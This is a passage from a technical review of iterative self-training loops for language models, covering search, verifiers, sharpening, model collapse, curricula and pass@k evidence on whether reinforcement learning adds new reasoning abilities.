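Search also seems to be why further rounds kept helping. To test this, Guan and colleagues trained the base model on correct solutions sampled from the third-round model without search. The resulting model scored 72.4 on MATH-500, or 73.4 when a reward model chose the best of 32 samples. Both scores are below the third-round model's 75.8. Training on solutions found by search gave 78.4. With simple sampling, scores would probably have peaked after three rounds.

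Guan and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because they were running out of usable problems, although scores on the harder tests were still rising. They checked 20 of the problems that remained unsolved and found that 19 had wrong answers in the dataset.

### Harder problems in every round

The longest runs use tiny networks and problems that a program can generate without limit. Lee and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter transformer on two million correct sums with numbers of up to 16 digits. They wrote the digits in reverse, so that each digit of the answer depends on only a few digits of the question. The trained network can usually add slightly longer numbers than any it has seen. In each round it answered 50,000 sums one digit longer than before, and these answers joined the training data:

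$$D_r = \{(x, M_{r-1}(x)) : x \text{ has } 16 + r \text{ digits}\}.$$

The network reached almost perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums, even though nothing checked its answers. This works only if each round adds very few errors. If accuracy fell by 1 per cent of its value every round, only 43 per cent of the answers would be right after 84 rounds.

Accuracy on other tasks did collapse without a filter. When Lee and colleagues wrote the digits in the normal order, performance broke down within ten rounds. Wrong answers tended to be too short because the network had skipped digits. Discarding answers noticeably shorter than the longest in their batch fixed this, and after 60 rounds the network was still more than 98 per cent accurate on 70-digit sums.

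Multiplication needed a stronger filter. After seven unfiltered rounds, a network that had started with products of five-digit numbers got only 13.7 per cent of six-digit products right. Lee and colleagues then trained five networks from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. For five-digit by six-digit products, the networks averaged 31 per cent accuracy, but 93.3 per cent of the answers that passed the vote were right. Together with the length filter, voting brought the networks to nearly perfect accuracy on nine-digit products by round 31. In a separate maze-solving task, a vote among three networks worked about as well as a program that checked every move.

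The networks became better at generalising as training continued. In reversed addition and in copying strings of digits, the range of longer problems that a network could already solve grew steadily from round to round. Later rounds can therefore take bigger steps. Suppose a network can always handle numbers 10 per cent longer than those it has practised. Its reach after $r$ rounds is then

$$L_r = L_0 \times 1.1^{\,r},$$

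and going from 16 to 100 digits takes about 20 rounds instead of 84. With a faster schedule of this kind, Lee and colleagues got to ten-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. This is compounding in Strozzi's sense, since the gains accelerate. However, the schedule used test accuracy to decide how far each step should go, and a developer without the correct answers would need another guide.

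Later rounds also made the networks more tolerant of wrong answers in their training data, which Lee and colleagues tested by inserting some at round 5 and at round 20. But more training did not correct old mistakes. Accuracy on sums that a network had once answered wrongly fell further, even as the network moved on to longer numbers.

These results are hard to transfer to ordinary reasoning. Adding longer numbers means applying the same procedure more times, and the number of digits measures difficulty exactly. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a comparable measure for mathematics problems in general. The method also requires the model to get some slightly harder problems right from the start, which it couldn't do for multiplication without written steps.

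### What the longer runs share

Both longer-running designs kept producing correct solutions to problems the model could not solve a round earlier. rStar-Math did this on a fixed set of problems by improving the search, and the arithmetic experiments did it by making the problems harder. STaR and ReST-EM sample from the same questions in the same way every round, so each round tends to return more solutions to problems the model can already solve. HSIR used the same questions as those two methods but put more effort into finding solutions to the difficult ones, and it kept improving after the other two had begun to decline.

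The longer runs also kept errors out of the training data. rStar-Math ran code and used a retrained scorer, while most of the arithmetic tasks used votes or length checks. But these features don't guarantee steady gains, since OptProver's progress slowed even though it had both search and a perfect verifier.

The number of rounds is a poor measure of how much training a loop involves. A round of reversed addition adds 50,000 short examples and takes 1,500 training steps. A round of rStar-Math makes 16 attempts at each of 747,000 problems, or nearly 12 million in total. Whether gains continue also depends on how researchers measure progress. A fixed test has a maximum score, so gains on it must eventually shrink, while the arithmetic experiments measured how long the numbers could get.

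Apart from the arithmetic runs, these loops lasted two to five rounds on fixed sets of problems, and none of the models they trained had more than 8 billion parameters. Limited computing power was one reason. Zhong and colleagues cite it for stopping their main experiments at three rounds, and Guan and colleagues cite it for running all four rounds on only one model. An early plateau under these conditions is weak evidence that a large laboratory would also plateau early, because it can keep writing new problems and use far more computing power for search.

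Some evidence suggests that stronger models benefit more. EvoCoT helped Llama least, and pretrained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters extended reversed addition faster than the 14-million-parameter network. But on the medical questions, later rounds helped less for both a 3B and a 7B model. HSIR's first round added 6.7 points to the 3B model and 4.9 to the 7B one, and the next two rounds together added only 1.9 and 1.4. Little has been published about repeated rounds in much larger models. DeepSeek's step from Dev2 to Dev3, at 671 billion parameters, was a single round, and Deep Cogito has not published scores for each round of its loop.

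## Why do the gains shrink?

Each round closes part of the gap between the model's own answers and its amplified ones. With a perfect verifier, progress stops once the model reliably solves every problem it could occasionally solve before. Mistakes by the verifier can stop progress earlier or reverse it.

### A loop with a perfect verifier

Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each of 60 per cent of the problems on a test, and never solves the rest. In each round it makes four attempts at every problem, and a perfect verifier picks out a correct attempt if there is one. Training then closes half the gap between the model's single attempts and its best of four. If $p$ is the chance of solving a solvable problem in one attempt, the next model's chance is

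$$p' = p + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(1-(1-p)^4\big) - p\Big].$$

| After round | Solvable problems, one attempt | Solvable problems, best of four | All problems, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.995 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.9997 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The first two rounds gain about the same amount because the second has a better teacher. By then the teacher is almost perfect on the solvable problems, so each further round roughly halves the gap between overall accuracy and its limit of 0.60. Accuracy cannot pass that limit because attempts at the other problems never produce a correct solution. Making 16 attempts instead of four would raise accuracy after three rounds from 0.52 to 0.55, but the limit would stay the same.

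The ceiling rises only when the model starts to solve problems it used to fail every time. Practice on one problem may help with another that needs similar steps. If the model went from no chance to a 5 per cent chance of solving a tenth of all the problems, the ceiling would rise to 0.70, and three more rounds would raise the chance on those problems to 0.47. Developers can also add new problems at the edge of the model's ability, as in the arithmetic experiments, or give hints, as STaR does. A better base model can solve more of the problems from the start.

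Stronger search can help because a problem that a real model seems never to solve is usually one it solves very rarely. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, four attempts will solve the problem 0.4 per cent of the time and a thousand attempts 63 per cent of the time.

### The generation-verification gap

Now suppose there is no answer key and the loop trains on a majority vote. The model gets a problem right 40 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60 per cent. A majority of three attempts is right with probability

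$$3(0.4)^2(0.6) + (0.4)^3 = 0.352.$$

The vote is less accurate than a single attempt, so training on it makes the model worse. If each round moves the model's accuracy halfway to the vote's, it falls from 0.40 to 0.38, 0.35 and then 0.31. If the wrong answers were all different, the vote would be right about half the time, with ties broken at random, and training on it would help.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a measure of how much a verifier can offer. Let $J(f)$ be the accuracy of a model $f$, and let $f_g$ be the distribution of its answers after a verifier $g$ has filtered them. The generation-verification gap is

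$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

Say a model is right half the time on some question, and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. Then $0.45/(0.45+0.30)$, or 60 per cent, of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is 10 percentage points. The relative gap is this gap divided by the room left for improvement, here 50 points, or 20 per cent. For a whole test, Song and colleagues average the relative gap over questions. If training copies the filtered answers with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the next model's accuracy rises by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

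In the experiments, pretrained models generated 128 answers to each question and judged those answers themselves. The table shows results for the Qwen-2 family. The first figure is accuracy before filtering and the second is the gap, both in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | Trivia questions | 4×4 Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2, +0.6 | 6.5, −0.1 | 0.7, −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 48.8, +2.8 | 13.9, 0.0 | 0.6, 0.0 |
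| 7B | 76.4, +2.0 | 29.1, +0.8 | 2.1, −0.1 |
| 72B | 81.7, +2.1 | 41.5, +0.3 | 8.8, +17.0 |

The trivia gaps are close to zero because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. A finished Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models could check one. On GSM8K, the gap in percentage points shows no clear trend as models get larger, but the relative gap grows from 1.6 to 14.3 per cent. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in other model families and suggest that, with a suitable way of judging answers, the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. Some of their figures depart from this trend, and instruction-tuned models did not always follow it.

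They then ran the loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. With a cruder judging method that only compared the probabilities of the words "Correct" and "Incorrect", the 7B model's gap almost vanished after one round. Part of the first-round gain in the 7B and 14B models' scores came from learning to put the answer in the required format, so their mathematics improved less than their scores did.

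The answers also became less varied. Over successive rounds, the 7B model's pass@k rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$. Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with other verifiers and traced the drop at large $k$ to the verifier. The drop disappeared when they used the true answers as labels but remained when the 72B model was the judge, because even this stronger judge accepted some wrong answers and training concentrated the 7B model on them. There is a separate dispute over whether loops with reliable checks also narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

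### Sharpening

A model that judges its own answers receives no new information, so any improvement must come from knowledge it has but does not use reliably. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of self-training as sharpening, which moves probability towards the responses the model rates most highly. Its theorems use the simplest rating, the probability that the original model gives to the whole response.

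A model can easily compute that probability for a given response, but finding the most probable response is hard. Suppose a model begins an answer with token A 60 per cent of the time and token B 40 per cent. A has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete response that starts with A has a probability of 6 per cent. B has one continuation with a probability of 90 per cent, so that complete response has a probability of 36 per cent. If the model always takes the most likely next token, it starts with A and misses the most probable response. Five random samples include that response 89 per cent of the time, and the model can then identify it by comparing the samples' probabilities.

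Let $y^*(x)$ be the original model's most probable response to question $x$. Huang and colleagues call a new model $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if it gives $y^*(x)$ a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions. The cost of getting there depends on the coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the original model. If the best response has a probability of 1/4 on half the questions and 1/100 on the other half, $C$ is 52. A few questions with very unlikely best responses can make it enormous.

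The main theorem covers a method that samples $N$ responses to each question, keeps the most probable one and fine-tunes on it. With probability $1-\rho$, it produces a sharpened model from a total of

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}\right)$$

samples, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. For a fixed $\delta$, this is close to the best possible. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with $C$ and $1/\epsilon^2$. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for exploring can avoid the dependence on $C$ for some kinds of model, provided the best response has a clear lead over the runner-up.

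The theorem assumes that some model in $\Pi$ matches the filtered responses exactly, but it does not require the most probable response, $y^*$, to be correct. If $y^*$ has probability $p$, keeping the most probable of $N$ samples raises its probability to $1-(1-p)^N$. This is the formula from the worked example, except that $p$ is now the probability of the most probable response instead of a correct one. Further rounds keep the same target $y^*$, so accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which the original model's most probable response is correct.

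Huang and colleagues tested the method with 50 samples per question. Compared with always choosing the original model's most likely next token, the method raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19 per cent in relative terms on MATH, 12 per cent on a set of logic questions and 2 per cent on GSM8K. They had picked promising combinations of model and task and reported the best checkpoint, so typical gains are probably smaller. In some other cases, choosing among more samples lowered accuracy. The most probable response is often a short one that skips the reasoning, and a weak model's probabilities are poor predictors of which answers are correct.

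### Too easy, too hard or too little data

Chang and colleagues' proof that STaR can converge on correct reasoning doesn't show gains levelling off, because it assumes plenty of samples and training that fits them exactly. In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of unlimited samples. They point out that with unlimited samples one round would be enough, since the filtered data would contain only correct answers and the model would copy them perfectly.

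Their basic loop is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a perfect verifier and one answer to each of $n$ questions. If accuracy is $x$ before the round, then with high probability it is at least

$$F(x) = 1 - \gamma - \frac{c_\delta\,\nu}{c\,\sqrt{x - c_{\delta'}\,\nu}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt n},$$

afterwards. Here $\gamma$ is the share of questions on which the model does unusually badly, meaning that its chance of success is less than $c$ times its average accuracy. In the worked example, the 40 per cent of problems with no real chance of success would all count towards $\gamma$, which gives the same ceiling of 0.60. The constants $c_\delta$ and $c_{\delta'}$ depend on how much confidence the guarantee requires, and $c_\delta$ also grows with the number of models that training could produce. The last term is a penalty for limited data. It shrinks as $n$ grows, and also as $x$ grows,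 because a better model supplies more correct answers to train on.

With $\gamma = 0.05$ and a penalty of $0.2/\sqrt{x}$, ignoring the small correction under the root, a model that starts at 0.20 accuracy has guarantees of 0.50, 0.67 and 0.71 after successive rounds, and the guarantee hardly rises after that. For a model that starts at 0.04 the guarantee is worthless, and for one that starts at 0.80 it is only 0.73. The guarantee improves from round to round only for starting accuracies between about 0.05 and 0.71. Asking four times as many questions halves the penalty and widens that range to between about 0.01 and 0.84. These are lower bounds, so they don't prove that a model outside the range will get worse.

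Liu and colleagues tested the predictions on GSM8K, with 2,400 questions per round, and on easier school mathematics questions from the DeepMind Mathematics dataset, with 400. The table gives accuracy before training and after each of three rounds.

| Model | GSM8K | Easier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0 → 3.6 → 3.1 → 2.7 | 18.9 → 35.2 → 36.4 → 36.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.1 → 7.0 → 6.0 → 5.6 | 37.0 → 46.0 → 51.0 → 54.4 |
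| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.4 → 11.8 → 13.0 → 13.6 | 55.9 → 61.3 → 67.3 → 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1 → 19.2 → 20.2 → 20.2 | 74.0 → 77.0 → 81.4 → 83.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.5 → 28.7 → 29.8 → 30.7 | 85.1 → 86.7 → 90.9 → 92.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 38.6 → 41.5 → 43.1 → 43.8 | 97.9 → 95.7 → 96.2 → 96.7 |

The GSM8K scores are so low because the models were prompted to give only the final answer. The tests therefore measure how well a loop teaches models to answer directly, which was also difficult in Yu and colleagues' experiment. They are weaker evidence about loops that train on reasoning traces.

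The broad pattern fits the theory. The models for which GSM8K was hardest gained nothing, as did the one for which the easier set was nearly trivial, while those in between mostly improved. But the two Llama models' declines on GSM8K amount to about four and six questions out of 1,319, which could be chance. The amount of accepted data also doesn't fully explain the gains. The smallest model began with about 70 correct answers to train on for GSM8K and about 75 for the easier set, yet it gained 16 points on the easier set in one round. Some of that gain may have come from learning the answer format.

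The evidence on data is clearer. For Qwen3 8B on GSM8K, which started at 27.5 per cent, the final score depended on the number of questions per round:

| Questions per round | Accuracy after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 600 | 23.5 |
| 1,200 | 28.1 |
| 1,800 | 30.3 |
| 2,400 | 30.7 |

With 600 questions, the model had only about 165 correct answers to learn from in the first round, and its accuracy fell to 21.6 per cent. With 2,400 questions and up to 16 attempts at each, its accuracy reached 32.9 per cent.

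*Spend Wisely* (2025), a study of how to divide a budget between rounds, reports that later rounds may need more data than earlier ones. When every round used the same amount of data, accuracy rose at first and then fell, even though a reward model filtered the answers. When the amount grew from round to round, accuracy generally kept rising, though it sometimes declined after very long training. Liu and colleagues' bound gives a possible reason, since a larger $n$ raises the level at which the guarantee flattens out.

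### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

Extra attempts also change which problems the model trains on. Suppose it solves an easy problem 90 per cent of the time and a hard one 10 per cent of the time. With one attempt at each, the easy problem is nine times as likely to enter the training set. If the model gets up to 16 attempts and the developers keep only the first correct answer, the easy problem enters almost every time and the hard one 81 per cent of the time, so the imbalance mostly disappears. If they kept every correct answer, the easy problem would still supply nine times as many answers on average, however many attempts the model made. ReST-EM limits this imbalance by capping the number of solutions kept per problem.

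An alternative is to choose harder questions as the model improves. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an easy-to-hard order gives a better guarantee than using the same mixture of questions in every round. Neighbouring levels must differ enough in difficulty for the order to matter, but not so much that the model is unprepared for the next level. Each round must also have enough questions. In a test on finding shortest paths through small networks, the easy-to-hard order usually began to perform better at between 2,000 and 3,000 questions per round.

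Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B separately on ten kinds of mathematics question, over three rounds. In nine of the ten, the best schedule favoured one difficulty level in each round but still mixed in the others. The gain over a fixed mixture ranged from 0.3 to 17.1 percentage points, and was under 3 points for six of the ten. For finding the nearest whole-number root, a mild version of the schedule gained 2.5 points, while moving strictly from easy to medium to hard lost 6.6. They had left out kinds of question on which the levels barely differed or the schedule had little effect, so the average benefit is probably smaller than in these results.

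### Collapse without a filter

Training on unfiltered output can make models worse, rather than just causing their gains to level off. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied models that were each trained on text generated by the previous one. They define model collapse as a process in which generated data pollutes the next model's training set, so that successive models represent the original distribution less accurately. Rare cases disappear first, and later models may produce a narrow range of outputs that bears little resemblance to the original data.

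Sampling alone can cause this. If one solution in a hundred uses an unusual method, a set of 100 samples has a 37 per cent chance of including no examples of it. A model that exactly copies a set without the method will never use it, and neither will its successors. Given enough generations, a finite set of possibilities shrinks to one. Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for a bell curve when each generation estimates the mean and variance from a fixed number of the previous generation's samples. The variance shrinks to zero, and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

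They also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model wrote a continuation for every passage in the training set, and the next generation trained on these continuations. Later generations were worse at predicting real text. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance fell only slightly when each generation's training set kept a random 10 per cent of the original data.

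Unlike this experiment, reasoning loops such as STaR and ReST-EM keep only answers that pass a check, and the answer key adds information the model did not produce. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob et al., 2024) argues that such selection can prevent collapse even when the verifier is imperfect.

Their theorem concerns a simple classifier that learns from generated yes-or-no labels. Let $e$ be the share of wrong labels, and suppose the verifier keeps correct ones with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering when $(1-e)\phi > e\psi$, or

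$$e < e^* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate below this threshold and always wrong above it. Without a filter, the threshold is 50 per cent. A verifier that keeps 90 per cent of correct labels and 60 per cent of wrong ones raises it to 60 per cent. The switch is this sharp only when the data is unlimited and the verifier judges each example independently. In a related analysis of linear regression, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that the benefit of filtering depends on the number of samples, how biased the verifier is and how strictly it selects.

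Feng and colleagues also trained a transformer to compute the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. An answer counted as correct if its error was within 1 per cent. The model's direct answers were correct 20.2 per cent of the time. A search that kept 50 candidate answers found a correct one 60.4 per cent of the time, but the candidate with the highest probability under the model was correct 19.2 per cent of the time. Sharpening would fail here, although an outside verifier would often have a correct answer to select.

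On this task and on news summaries written by Llama 2, models trained on unfiltered output did worse than the model that produced it, even with more data. Filtering the output could produce models that did better, even with some imperfect filters. The stronger Llama 3 was worse at judging Llama 2's summaries than Llama 2 itself. On GSM8K, by contrast, Song and colleagues found that larger models within a family were better judges. A developer therefore needs to test a verifier on the outputs it will filter.

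## Do the rounds add new abilities or make old ones reliable?

Training a model on its own successes may only make it more reliable at what it could already do, even if every success was checked correctly. Researchers usually test this by comparing pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, before and after training. If training only makes known solutions more likely, pass@1 rises, but the untrained model catches up when both get enough attempts. If training adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead. Models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics have mostly lost their lead at large k, while some models distilled from a stronger teacher have kept it.

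### How two curves cross

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two models answering the same three questions. One model solves each question half the time, while the other solves two of them 90 per cent of the time and the third only 0.3 per cent.

| Attempts per question | 1 | 2 | 16 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even model, pass@k (per cent) | 50.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
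| Uneven model, pass@k (per cent) | 60.1 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 84.5 |

The uneven model does better than the even one with a single attempt per question, but worse with two or more. Training that raised accuracy on the two easier questions but lowered it on the third would turn the even model into the uneven one.

### Yue and colleagues' experiments

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) applied this test to a wide range of models. It compared each model trained by reinforcement learning, mostly GRPO, to the model it started from.

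| Task | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B; Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B; Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct; DeepSeek's 14B student | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The largest k was typically 128, 256 or 1,024, depending on the test. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the starting models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and usually went ahead. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the pretrained 32B model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

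The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. On AIME 2024, the pretrained 7B model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a set of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also tracked a 7B Qwen model through a longer training run on 2,000 competition problems, holding back 821 similar problems for testing.

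| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

As training continued, the model's single answers kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Overfitting may explain part of the drop, because at 128 questions per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems. After 150 steps, the drop was less than a point. Of the six reinforcement-learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared on these test problems, three ended slightly above the base model at pass@256. So there is stronger evidence that this training added little than that it necessarily reduces the range of problems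 a model can solve.

DeepSeek's distilled 7B student, trained on R1's traces, stayed well above its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, at every k. When another team trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning, the trained version's lead on AIME 2024 disappeared as k grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that a student can learn new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher, while current reinforcement learning works with patterns the model already has.

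### Why the hardest problems lose out

GRPO gives a model no training signal from a problem when every attempt in a group fails. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a group of eight attempts will all fail 92 per cent of the time. Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that these failed groups don't directly reward wrong answers, but updates on easier problems change the same weights and can make a rare correct solution rarer before training has had a chance to strengthen it.

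Kim and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each MATH-500 question from a 1.5B Qwen mathematics model, before and after reinforcement learning. Of the questions the model solved 65 to 128 times before training, 83 per cent rose above 128 afterwards. Of the 18 it solved one to four times before training, 11 stayed in that range and three dropped to zero. The share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) barely changed, going from 97.2 to 97.0 per cent.

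Zhou tried to preserve the rare solutions. If the untrained model failed a problem in all eight trial attempts, Zhou skipped the usual update for that problem and instead kept the model close to its original probabilities. This raised pass@256 on competition problems to 73.0 per cent, compared with 68.3 for ordinary GRPO and 69.1 for the untrained model, and pass@1 rose too. These results suggest that the narrowing is avoidable. The paper does not independently confirm the crossing, because its figures for the untrained model and one GRPO run are identical to Yue and colleagues' at both ends of the curve.

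Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion without further training. They had a pretrained 4B Qwen model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used its trained version's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4 per cent of the time. This raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, nearly matching the trained model's 19.3. Making the pretrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained one does, alone raised it to 13.2. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model 61.4. Running two models at once is too slow for ordinary use, but the experiment shows that most of the gain came from relatively few token choices and was possible without losing as much variety as the trained model did.

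The crossing also appears in newer models. *What Broke & Why*, a report from November 2026, found that training a 14B Qwen3 model raised its pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. The report takes this as evidence that training did not expand the model's abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5B model got right only after training. Before training, the model could still solve all 29 within 64 attempts. The same paper finds that short training mostly teaches answer formats, but longer training modestly improves reasoning.

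### New knowledge or new reasoning patterns?

A teacher's traces contain both ways of reasoning and facts about the subject, and DeepSeek's student could have benefited from either. To try to separate the two, Kim and colleagues had the 1.5B mathematics model attempt 7,500 training questions 256 times each and dropped every question it never solved. QwQ-32B, a stronger model, then wrote solutions to the remaining questions, and the 1.5B model trained on up to four correct solutions per question. This was meant to teach the student how QwQ reasons without teaching it mathematics beyond its reach.

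This student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60 to 68 per cent, but its advantage over its starting model shrank as k grew and eventually reversed. DeepSeek's public 1.5B student, which began as the same model, kept its lead. On AIME 2025 it reached a pass@256 of 70.0 per cent, compared with 56.7 per cent for the starting model, which did no better with 512 attempts. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation lets a model solve new problems only when it adds new knowledge, and that learning reasoning patterns alone makes existing abilities more reliable.

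The experiment supports the part about reliability better than the part about knowledge. DeepSeek's student had a different teacher and at least 26 times as many training samples. Those samples probably included problems that the starting model could not solve, and their solutions may teach longer or more complicated reasoning as well as new facts. A cleaner test would keep the teacher and the number of traces the same and vary only whether the student could already solve the questions. The gap on AIME 2025 is only four problems out of 30. Hu and colleagues' student had a much higher pass@8 after training on only 920 traces, but eight attempts are too few to show whether its starting model would have caught up with more.

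Another experiment by Kim and colleagues complicates the idea that reinforcement learning only repeats old solutions. They fine-tuned the untrained 1.5B model on its own correct answers, up to eight per question, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Its test accuracy rose only from 62.6 to 63.4 per cent. When they instead fine-tuned it on correct answers from the version trained by reinforcement learning, its accuracy reached 74.2 per cent, close to that version's own 74.8. Kim and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning produced better answers than any the untrained model could give. But reinforcement learning may instead have made a few good kinds of answer much more common, and a random choice of the untrained model's correct answers may have included many poor ones.

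### Longer training, harder problems and tools

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the runs they tested were too short and too narrow. The ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) team trained models for longer and on more kinds of task. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ProRL team found new reasoning patterns after training, but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. The team suspected that earlier runs, often confined to mathematics, had stopped before the models began to explore much. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run seems to be evidence against this, but it reused the same 2,000 problems. Both results can hold if what matters is new and varied problems rather than the number of steps.

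The most direct attempt to move the limit came in June 2026. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, which sorts the problems into five levels, from those it solves at once to those it never solves.
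2. A teacher writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the model solves very rarely or not at all, and the model trains on them.
3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of levels that includes the hardest problems and, usually, enough solvable ones to produce some rewards.

The teacher's solutions are meant to give the model a small chance on problems where it had none, so that some groups contain both right and wrong attempts. After training, pass@256 averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 was 9.8 points higher, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, test problems left unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The models solved 226 problems they had previously missed and failed on 38 they had previously solved.

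Some of this gain may come from fixing basic failures. Cai and colleagues' Qwen3 8B model started with a pass@1 of zero on AIME 2024, although Zhang and colleagues measured 20 per cent for the pretrained model of that family and size. Another of the five, DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen3 8B, also started at zero, yet Wen and colleagues considered the same model good enough to check competition solutions. Scores this low suggest that the test setup, perhaps the prompt or a length limit, kept the models from showing their ability, and training may have taught them to work within it. On AIME 2025, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3 8B's pass@256 from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, a slightly larger gain than the curriculum produced.

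Tools may allow a different kind of gain, because a search or a program gives the model information it did not have. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. The harder questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, each of up to five rounds, the untrained model solved 77 of 100 such questions. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, gaining five and losing one. A copy trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 training problems solved 73, so imitation can also narrow what a model can do.

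These numbers are small. On mathematics questions, which were not part of the training, the model trained by reinforcement learning gained three and lost three, which suggests roughly how much the lists vary by chance. However, the lead over the untrained model widened with more attempts, unlike in most mathematics experiments.

### Lucky guesses

A correct final answer can come from bad reasoning, and more attempts make it more likely that at least one will. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked answers at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts on about 64 per cent of problems. Language models don't guess like that, but a model that varies its answers has more chances to reach the right one by luck than a model that keeps repeating the same answer.

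*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. On a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers, an untrained 7B model "solved" every question when given 8,192 attempts.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest questions that each 7B model had solved. On GSM8K, the untrained model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing easily guessed questions, the figures were five of six clear cases for the untrained model and four of six for the trained one. Guessing did not seem to favour the untrained model much in this small sample. The curves also crossed on programming tests, where a guess rarely passes every unit test.

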